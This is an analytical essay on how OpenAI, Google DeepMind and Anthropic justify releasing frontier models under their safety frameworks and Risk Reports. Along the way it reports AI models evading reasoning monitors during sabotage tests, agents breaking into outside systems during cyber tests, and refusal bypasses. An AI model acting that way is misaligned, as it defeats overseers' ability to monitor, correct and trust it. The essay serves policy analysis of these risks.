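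Google DeepMind wrote in the same post that it addresses risks in proportion to their severity, which fits the first meaning better. It also presents the framework as a way to enable Google's innovation, so the second is still possible. Readers could tell which one the company means if it published a case where it accepted a risk for a very useful model that it would have rejected for an ordinary one.

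Without such a case, acceptable risk is whatever the governance body accepts. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement, especially because of the Tracked Capability Levels and a higher security standard. It also finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

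According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. A company that spends heavily to protect its model's weights achieves less if thieves can steal similar weights from another company. The same concern led OpenAI to write its marginal-risk clause.

### How OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6.2 Astra

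OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and rates its cyber abilities Critical. It had made most of the case for releasing such a model when it launched the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security rules. It also held back some training after agents running one of its cyber tests, ExploitGym, broke into systems at Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident.

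On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

It is hard to tell whether this satisfied the promise to halt development. The 2025 framework contains no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. In September the company said its safeguards had to cover criminals using the model and the model taking harmful actions by itself. These goals are reasonable, but they do not show how much protection OpenAI would have considered too little.

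To guard against criminal use, OpenAI relied on training Astra to refuse, filters that detect misuse, stricter treatment of accounts it considered risky, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. In a test using known tricks for getting around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyber misuse, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The filters and account checks therefore have to stop most of the attackers who get past the model's refusals.

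OpenAI relied on alignment training and automated monitors to guard against harmful actions by the model itself. The monitors read the model's reasoning and can stop a task. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

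Later that month, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the company had pulled the release of GPT-6.1, the next version. OpenAI was therefore still willing to hold back a model after releasing a Critical one.

**The November decision.** OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's dangerous abilities, the safeguards and the ways they might fail. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the summary of the assessment, in which OpenAI again rates the model Critical for cyber abilities. OpenAI also rates it High for self-improvement, the first such rating for a model it has released, and writes that it has "applied our strongest safeguards yet". This compares the safeguards with earlier ones, but the test under the framework is whether they are strong enough for this model. A company can improve its safeguards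 with every release and still fall behind if its models become dangerous faster.

There were some signs of this. OpenAI reported that the new models had become easier to trick in some ways, and in response it adjusted what they would refuse. Mowshowitz says this only partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz expects that monitoring the model's reasoning will soon have little value in the cases where it matters most, though he accepts that it can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape for now.

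An outside test shows more clearly how the layers work together, although it concerned biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological work. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters had been compensating for a weakness in the model's own training. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the launch.

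The reasoning in the quoted summary is based on abilities and safeguards, and does not mention help to defenders. OpenAI argued for the model's usefulness in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, where it promised better professional work at lower cost.

Help to defenders was a factor in OpenAI's September decision about who would get access to which functions. OpenAI called it "a central pillar of our safety approach", and planned to give the advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company also expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive work, and intended to adjust them. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test for one such problem, how often the model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI weighed benefits against risks in these decisions, but only after it had decided that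 the model could be released.

A benefit-risk analysis of GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed at least one more estimate, the number of extra flaws defenders would find and repair by using it instead of GPT-6 Astra, which was already available. OpenAI may well have had a good case that this number was large, since its own tests showed steep improvement from Sol to Astra. But if the number was small, delaying the release until monitoring improved would have done defenders little harm.

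### Fixed limits or weighing

Fixed limits are meant to stop a company from making excuses to release a model that exceeds them. The company sets them before it has a model to sell, when nobody yet knows how much money a delay would cost. By the time the model exists, its developers have spent months on it and can easily think of people it would help.

Estimates of catastrophic risk are too uncertain to restrain these companies. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion in benefits but might cause a $500 billion disaster. Releasing it has a positive expected value if the chance of disaster is below 0.4%. An analyst who estimates the chance at 0.2% would release the model, and one who estimates it at 0.8% would not. No available test can show which analyst is right, so a company that wants to release the model can choose the lower figure in good faith.

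Supporters of weighing reply that a limit based only on risk gives some bad answers. Suppose a company refuses any release with more than a 0.1% chance of the same $500 billion disaster, and has two models to consider:

| Model | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Benefit | Fixed limit | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12% | $600 million | $5 billion | Refuse | Release |
| B | 0.08% | $400 million | $100 million | Release | Refuse |

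Blocking Model A under the fixed limit forgoes $4.4 billion in net benefit to avoid a slightly larger risk, which is the usual complaint about fixed limits. A less familiar problem is that the limit also allows Model B, whose benefits don't justify its risk. Weighing benefits against risks is stricter in that case. But the comparison assumes that someone knows the probabilities to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the argument for fixed limits is that nobody knows them that precisely.

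The companies that write these limits can also change them. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying that persuasion did not fit the new criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing and pointed out that the old framework had a Critical level for a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

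Words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable" cause a similar problem even when the rules aren't revised. An executive who wants to release a model can persuade himself that the safeguards are sufficient about as easily as that the benefits are large. If the benefits influence his decision, that influence doesn't appear in the record, so critics can't challenge it. This is a good reason to make companies write down how they weigh benefits against risks. Under European law, developers are asked to justify accepting a risk, and Anthropic has moved away from fixed limits towards explaining why the benefits justify the risks.

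A company can use both methods, first refusing any release option that exceeds a limit on catastrophic risk, then weighing benefits against risks for the options that remain. Meta's note about additional factors would allow this but does not require it. The first step would protect against overly optimistic estimates of catastrophic risk, and the second would prevent the release of Model B.

Model A is a harder case. The company could offer it only to vetted users, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cyber functions, and keep part of the $5 billion benefit while bringing the risk under the limit. Someone would still have to judge whether the restricted version met the limit, and at Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that person works for the company that wants to release the model. SecureBio could report a weakness to OpenAI, but OpenAI's leadership still decided whether to launch.

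## Anthropic's requirement to justify risks by benefits

Anthropic's release rules used to work much like OpenAI's, with thresholds of dangerous ability and a promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote them. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise and introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain whether it believes the risks of its models "are justified by corresponding benefits", and if so why. Four updates followed within five months:

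| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Introduces Risk Reports and drops the earlier promise |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research, and that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors of the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
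| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and the rules for models released between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Lets a report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, and requires Anthropic to disclose where it has removed text |

Anthropic's changelog records no change to the risk-benefit determination in any of these updates. The company updated the policy's web page again on 2 December 2026 but still listed version 3.4 as current, so the rule stayed the same.

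### The promise in earlier versions

The first policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, in place. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause. The required safeguards didn't depend on a model's benefits, so a model that could speed up cancer research needed the same ones as an equally dangerous model that couldn't.

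The promise had an exception, which GovAI traces through the early versions. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. But this exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

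Anthropic was also finding it harder to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. Anthropic admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

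### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

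The argument depends on how much a careful developer reduces the risk from other developers. Suppose three developers each pose a 1% chance of catastrophe, or about 3% in total. If one stops, the total falls to 2%. If it continues, its research and example have to halve the risk from the other two to bring the total down to the same 2%. If its models posed only a 0.2% risk, it would have to reduce the others' risk by only a tenth. The argument is therefore much stronger for a company whose models really are safer than its competitors'.

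This calculation leaves out some effects on both sides. If a company stops, its customers might move to a more dangerous model, which is a reason to continue. But a company that stays at the front may push its competitors to go faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall.

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic gave three further reasons:

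- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would help persuade them to act, but ambiguous results made a weak case.
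- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The old policy implied that later models would need extremely strong protection. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and likely to require government help.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a more detailed account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post expressing his own views. The company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models' weights from state-backed thieves by then unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or restricted releases so heavily that the effect was similar. Anthropic had left the higher safety levels mostly undefined, so it could have kept the promise by defining them leniently, but it thought this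 would defeat their purpose.

The new policy separates Anthropic's own commitments from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic will maintain or improve the filters, access controls and security it introduced in May 2025. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but does not treat as hard commitments. Many of the more demanding standards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone.

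### What a Risk Report must contain

The Anthropic policy sets out the contents in this order:

1. **Threat models.** Anthropic explains how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess and how each could come about.
2. **Evidence.** It gives test results and other evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves.
3. **Safeguards.** It describes the protections in place and how well they work, and adds anything else that matters to the analysis.
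4. **Risk from each threat.** It assesses the absolute risk left after safeguards, and says whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations. Where relevant, it also says whether it meets the standard it recommends there.
5. **Overall risk.** It combines these into one assessment.
6. **Risk-benefit determination.** It explains whether the benefits justify the risks.
7. **Plans.** It says how it will keep monitoring and reducing the risks.

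In each report, Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy changes to its safeguards, missed Roadmap goals, and decisions since the last report to use certain new models internally. It must say whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned since.

Within this structure, Anthropic has a lot of freedom in how it argues. For example, the misalignment chapter of the August 2026 report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which is odd evidence because the chapter is about whether Claude can be trusted.

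The policy sets few requirements for the determination itself. Its introduction refers to benefits "to the world", which seems to exclude Anthropic's revenue. But the company doesn't have to estimate the benefits, name a baseline or show who receives them. The policy also doesn't specify what happens if Anthropic concludes that the benefits do not justify the risks.

The comparison is also incomplete, because Risk Reports cover only catastrophic risks. Anthropic deals with ordinary harms in its usage policy and its research on social impacts. Suppose a group of models brings $10 billion in benefits, with an expected $8 billion in catastrophic harm and $3 billion in fraud and other ordinary harms. Anthropic could find the risks justified because the benefits exceed the catastrophic harm, even though the total harm is $11 billion.

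The policy also does not require a report to cover every kind of catastrophe. The compulsory threat models are known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. GovAI noted that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explanation, perhaps because Anthropic thought they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Version 3.4 still does not require reports to cover cyberattacks, though Anthropic can include them. If it leaves them out, it can count its models' help in repairing security flaws as a benefit without assessing the attacks that the same abilities make possible.

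### When competitors' models are part of the case

The policy requires more when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. Two conditions have to hold. Anthropic must have determined that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it must be justifying its decision partly by the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. The report then has to cover four more subjects:

- **Competitors.** What Anthropic knows about how its present and future models and safeguards compare with theirs.
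- **Their role in the assessment.** How much this comparison affected its conclusions about risk.
- **Benefits.** The benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy.
- **Advocacy.** What it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This is the only point where Anthropic promises a separate analysis of benefits. The analysis covers two decisions that need different baselines. Withdrawing an existing model would take away something its users depend on, while holding back a more advanced one would only deny them the improvement. A good case for maintaining existing models is therefore not enough to justify building stronger ones.

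The analysis may also count Anthropic's own influence as a benefit. This is reasonable if that influence makes other companies' models safer, as the argument for dropping the old promise assumes. However, this justification grows with the company's success, and the benefit is much harder to check than the number of repaired security flaws.

Showing that a model's marginal risk is low can't replace assessing its absolute risk. Anthropic has said it will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models.

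### Who approves a report

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

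After they approve the report, they promptly send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, together with their decisions and the internal criticism. Normally neither body has to agree, but both must explicitly approve the report if marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead.

The two rules on marginal risk have different thresholds. Anthropic has to add the extra contents if its case rests "partly" on marginal risk, but needs the additional approvals only if marginal risk plays a major role. A report could therefore discuss competitors at length and still need only the usual two approvals. The policy doesn't define "major", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what its terms mean.

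The value of the additional approvals depends on how independent the board and the Trust are. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. Version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust somewhat more information and power, including regular briefings and the power to demand an outside review.

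Employees are another possible check. Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July, Anthropic had promised in its policy to share the complete report with everyone with regular clearance. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

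### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer for any report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Trust can also require a review in other cases.

A highly capable model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if models normally became nine times better in a year, by some measure of scale and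 efficiency, they would have to become about 81 times better in a year.

Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive a nearly complete version of the report and publish their comments on its evidence, reasoning, redactions and key claims. The policy does not specifically call for them to assess whether the benefits are real, though they could dispute the determination that the benefits justify the risks as one of the key claims.

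Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by then, so the review can influence later decisions more easily than the current one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this.

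In November 2026 Anthropic came closer to having to use this procedure. In an amendment to its share prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. But according to the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the model itself did not appear to have met the threshold, so it is unclear whether any current model counts as highly capable. Anthropic plans to get outside review of its Risk Reports after the threshold is met, so the next report will probably have it.

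There is already some evidence that reviews can be useful. METR read an unredacted version of the August report's section on AI research and, according to Zinner, thought the public version understated how much progress had accelerated. Anthropic had published "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. Both are accurate, but readers need the more precise figure to see how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

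### Models released between reports

Companies release models more often than every three to six months, and a Risk Report can be up to 30 days out of date when it appears. Suppose Anthropic publishes one on 1 September that describes the situation as of 2 August. Anthropic could leave a model released on 3 August for the next report, which might not appear until 1 March. The public could use the model for almost seven months before Anthropic explained whether its benefits justified its risks.

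The delay is shorter for risks, because Anthropic must provide a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish a risk analysis for that model. The policy requires no separate analysis for smaller improvements.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant release decisions based on the company's risk assessments. For a model released between reports, this approval matters more than the determination in the previous report, which covered other models. The earlier determination can still help if the new model is similar, because Anthropic would only need to explain what had changed. It helps much less if the new model has abilities that no earlier model had.

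### A report that blocks nothing

Anthropic can state in a published Risk Report that a model poses a high risk and still release it. GovAI thinks that dropping the promise to pause makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been an obvious breach, and might have led regulators to intervene. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible warning. If Anthropic instead reported that the risk was unacceptably high but defended the release, the report would probably get much less attention.

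Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A company that has withdrawn one promise could withdraw another, including the promise to publish candid reports. The board must approve any changes to the policy. It has to consult the Trust but does not need its consent.

Karnofsky replies that the old promise made it harder to be honest. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold might force the company to stop for years, everyone writing the assessment would be under pressure to find that it hadn't. People writing a Risk Report don't have to prove that the company has met a standard, so it should be easier for them to describe the risk accurately. He also thinks that binding commitments can tie a company to the wrong measures, because nobody can predict which ones will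 matter most. Employees may then follow only the letter of a rule they consider unreasonable, or turn against safety rules in general.

He thinks a duty to publish can still change behaviour. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, employees considering a change would point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He concedes that the new policy does little to ensure that the reports are any good, and that it leaves the company free to do nothing as well as to do the right thing.

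Anthropic's announcement in November is some evidence for his argument about candour. The company said it had met a threshold that, under the old policy, might have required safeguards it could not have built in time. But it said this in a prospectus, where a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom. Securities law may have prompted the disclosure as much as the new policy did.

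Anthropic also still has some incentive to understate risk. If it calls the industry-wide risk high and relies on marginal risk, it has to write the extra analysis and may need the consent of the board and the Trust. It can avoid both by calling the risk moderate. This is a much weaker incentive than the prospect of a long pause.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay development or release in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether either situation applies. The commitments are weakest when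 Anthropic is in a close race with careless competitors, which is also when it is likely to be under the most pressure to release.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. The November pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported was voluntary, so critics who expected the company never to hold back without a binding promise were too pessimistic. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume, and it may choose differently when it is short of money or about to lose its lead.

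GovAI came to view the rewrite more favourably after studying it, partly because it had never expected Anthropic to keep the promise to pause. It preferred an honest policy to one that the company would ignore or escape through the exception. It also suggested a modest binding rule requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. No one would have to agree on an acceptable level of risk in advance, and the rule would apply whether or not the company's case relied on its competitors.

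## What Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports say about benefits

In its Risk Reports of February and August 2026, Anthropic concluded that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". It did so in August even though it had raised some of its risk ratings and found a serious gap in its safeguards since the February report.

### The February determination

Anthropic devoted almost all of the February report to risk. It rated four catastrophic risks, mainly as posed by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model:

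| Risk | What could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, for example by altering the results of safety research | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that the balance of power shifts or people lose control | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups get such a weapon with a model's help | Very low but not negligible |
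| New chemical and biological weapons | Teams with expert members make something far more damaging than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

For each risk, Anthropic assessed both the marginal risk from its own models and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

The determination is two sentences long. Anthropic first says that the risks are low, with a reservation about speeding up AI development elsewhere. It then concludes that its development and deployment of AI so far pass the test because they keep the company in a position to do "potentially beneficial" things. The summary at the front of the report repeats the conclusion but leaves out the reservation, which is the company's main doubt.

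Because the determination covers the whole company, Anthropic could reach the same conclusion even if one of its models did more harm than good.

### Three kinds of benefit

Anthropic counts only the benefits it brings beyond those of the AI industry as a whole. This baseline is sensible, but it leaves out nearly everything ordinary customers get from Claude, since many could switch to a competitor's model and lose very little.

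One kind of benefit comes from extra effort on especially valuable uses of AI, such as life sciences, education and healthcare. Anthropic gives non-profits discounts of 70–75%, and a dedicated team offers some socially valuable users the kind of support its biggest customers get. Anthropic has also built tools that connect Claude to scientific literature, and more than 10,000 scientists had used them in the previous 28 days.

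Anthropic also tries to reduce the burden of safety practices enough that competitors can adopt them. It argues that only a company selling frontier models can do this properly, because most of the work is refining the practices until the company can use them and remain competitive. Its examples include Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, and Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave.

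The third kind of benefit is information. Anthropic publishes tests of its models' dangerous abilities and data on how people use AI at work, and it advises governments on subjects such as export controls. Anthropic thinks people take this information and advice more seriously because it builds leading models. It also counts the Risk Reports themselves as part of this benefit.

Anthropic didn't estimate the size of any of these benefits. The only figures it gave were the discount and the number of scientists, and neither measures an effect on anyone's health, research or safety. Anthropic wrote that the section "may become more load-bearing" if risks rose, and that it might then go into more detail. This was reasonable if the risks were very low, since even modest benefits might then have been enough to outweigh them.

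### Speeding up everyone else

The determination's reservation is that Anthropic may be helping other developers build dangerous models sooner. Competitors can train their models on Claude's outputs, which Anthropic's terms forbid, or study Anthropic's models to learn how to improve their own. Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more. The developers who benefit may have weaker safeguards than Anthropic.

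Anthropic is unsure whether faster AI progress is bad overall. It leaves less time for safety research and for governments to write regulations. But it could also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian governments, and bring very advanced AI before there is enough computing power to speed up progress even more. Anthropic considers the effect hard to quantify and leaves it out of its four ratings. The effect therefore appears in the determination only as a caveat, although it could be larger than any of the risks Anthropic rated.

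### Why the ratings rose in August

In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, which replaced the sabotage category, as low, up from very low. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before, and the risk from biological weapons as low but not negligible.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real websites. Just before the report, it had rated the alignment risk of a new model, Claude Opus 5, as very low. In August, it said its arguments "likely still support" that rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic had asked Claude to review the draft, and Claude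 wrote that people inside the company had disagreed about the change in the misalignment rating.

Later evidence supports the higher rating. When Anthropic studied the incidents, it found that Claude Mythos 5, its most capable released model at the time, did unusually badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning. It is also unclear whether the company found every incident. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office listed this among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered.

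*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the calculation behind the rating. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three things:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards would miss

It applies this to known misalignment, to unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and to unknown misalignment that would appear in only a few. All the inputs are words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so nobody can multiply them. The post calls the attempt welcome but many of the arguments hand-wavy, because they rely on Anthropic not having seen evidence of a problem.

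Anthropic looks for such evidence partly by reading what its models write as they reason. But in August it disclosed that it had accidentally given its grading system access to this reasoning in some of its training, including 5.1% of the episodes for one model, Mythos Preview. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks the error substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview.

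### Eleven months without biological filters

Since May 2025, Anthropic has used filters to stop its more capable models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that until April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so the company's reviewers never saw these exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to make a known weapon.

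Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The gap probably did no harm, but it was still open when Anthropic published its February report. The company had relied on the filters when it rated the risk from known weapons as very low, and had not considered the contractor platforms. It now says the risk in February was low rather than very low, and thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

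Changing one rating from very low to low would probably not have changed the February determination. It is more worrying that Anthropic had described a safeguard in detail without knowing it was off for 50,000 people. Its ratings depend on many other safeguards that outsiders can't check either.

### Model 2

The August report also described Model 2, the system Anthropic was keeping for internal use. It was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. On CoBench, a test that asks models to diagnose technical problems Anthropic has already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

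Because Model 2 has no outside users, it doesn't directly help scientists or non-profits. The public benefits only from what Anthropic does with it, such as safety research. Keeping it internal prevents criminals from using it through a public service, but the model could still sabotage Anthropic's research, and someone could steal it. Model 2 could also help Anthropic build the next model sooner.

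The February argument also applies to Model 2. If the benefits come from Anthropic being at the frontier, they can justify anything that keeps it there, including a model the public never gets to use.

### What Anthropic counted as a benefit in August

The August benefit section, as Mowshowitz summarises it, has more about Anthropic's own restraint and its politics. It covers the company's delay in making Mythos Preview's abilities widely available while selected partners used the model to find security flaws. It also covers Anthropic's refusal to cross its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, and its opposition to a federal law that would override them. Work on beneficial deployments comes last in his list, which has no estimate of how large any of these benefits are.

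Anthropic lists its robust safeguards as a benefit, but its risk ratings already take them into account. A filter that stops Claude from helping a terrorist reduces a danger that Claude created, so it should not also count as a gain for the public. The example that the filter sets for other developers could fairly count as a benefit, but Anthropic would need to show that others had followed it.

Anthropic counts its partners' work on security flaws with Mythos Preview as a benefit, but does not list cyberattacks among the main risks, which its policy allows. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves to be included, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

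The treatment of jobs is similar. A comment on *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes a passage in which Anthropic presents its research on labour market disruption as part of its record. The research counts in Anthropic's favour, but any jobs that people lose because of Claude don't count against the company.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the August determination again included the phrase "societal cost-benefit test". Anthropic may well be right that its work passes this test at either level of risk. But Anthropic has never said how large the benefits are, so readers can't tell what level of risk would make its work fail.

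### What outside reviewers found

METR reviewed the February chapter on automated research, using some unpublished Anthropic material. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. One weakness was Anthropic's reliance on a survey of only 16 of its staff, who knew the model well but were judging their own employer's work.

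*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of a later model, makes a similar criticism. It agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the rare experts needed to make a new biological or chemical weapon, but finds that this judgement depends too heavily on a small number of human experts. In both cases the reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence for it. This is reassuring about the models they examined, but less so about the next ones, because weak evidence might not show when the conclusion no longer holds.

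Both reviews are about risk. Mowshowitz also considered the benefits, though he wasn't sure whether the section on them belonged in the report. It does, because Anthropic can't explain why benefits justify risks without describing the benefits. He found some merit in several of the claims but thought they fell far short of what he had hoped for from the company. He saw arguments for and against Anthropic's conclusion, but added that Anthropic "cannot be objective about this".

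He was more positive about the report as a whole. He had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed so many embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet about. However, he was inclined to rate the misalignment risk as medium. He also thought the Long-Term Benefit Trust should ask for an outside review next time.

### Could Anthropic use numbers?

Anthropic publishes figures on its benefits separately, in the 2026 Public Benefit Report. To be useful in a benefit-risk determination, such figures would have to measure what changed for people and how much of the change depended on Anthropic. Most companies find this harder than counting users. Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments* names health, science, education and economic opportunity as the areas where the company expects to do the most good soon, and each would need a different measure.

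The February report mentions 10,000 scientists but not how much time the tools save them, what that time is worth, or how much of it a competitor's tools would have saved anyway. If the tools save each scientist two hours a week, worth $50 an hour, the benefit is $52 million a year. But if a competitor's tools would have saved three quarters of that time, Anthropic's own contribution is $13 million.

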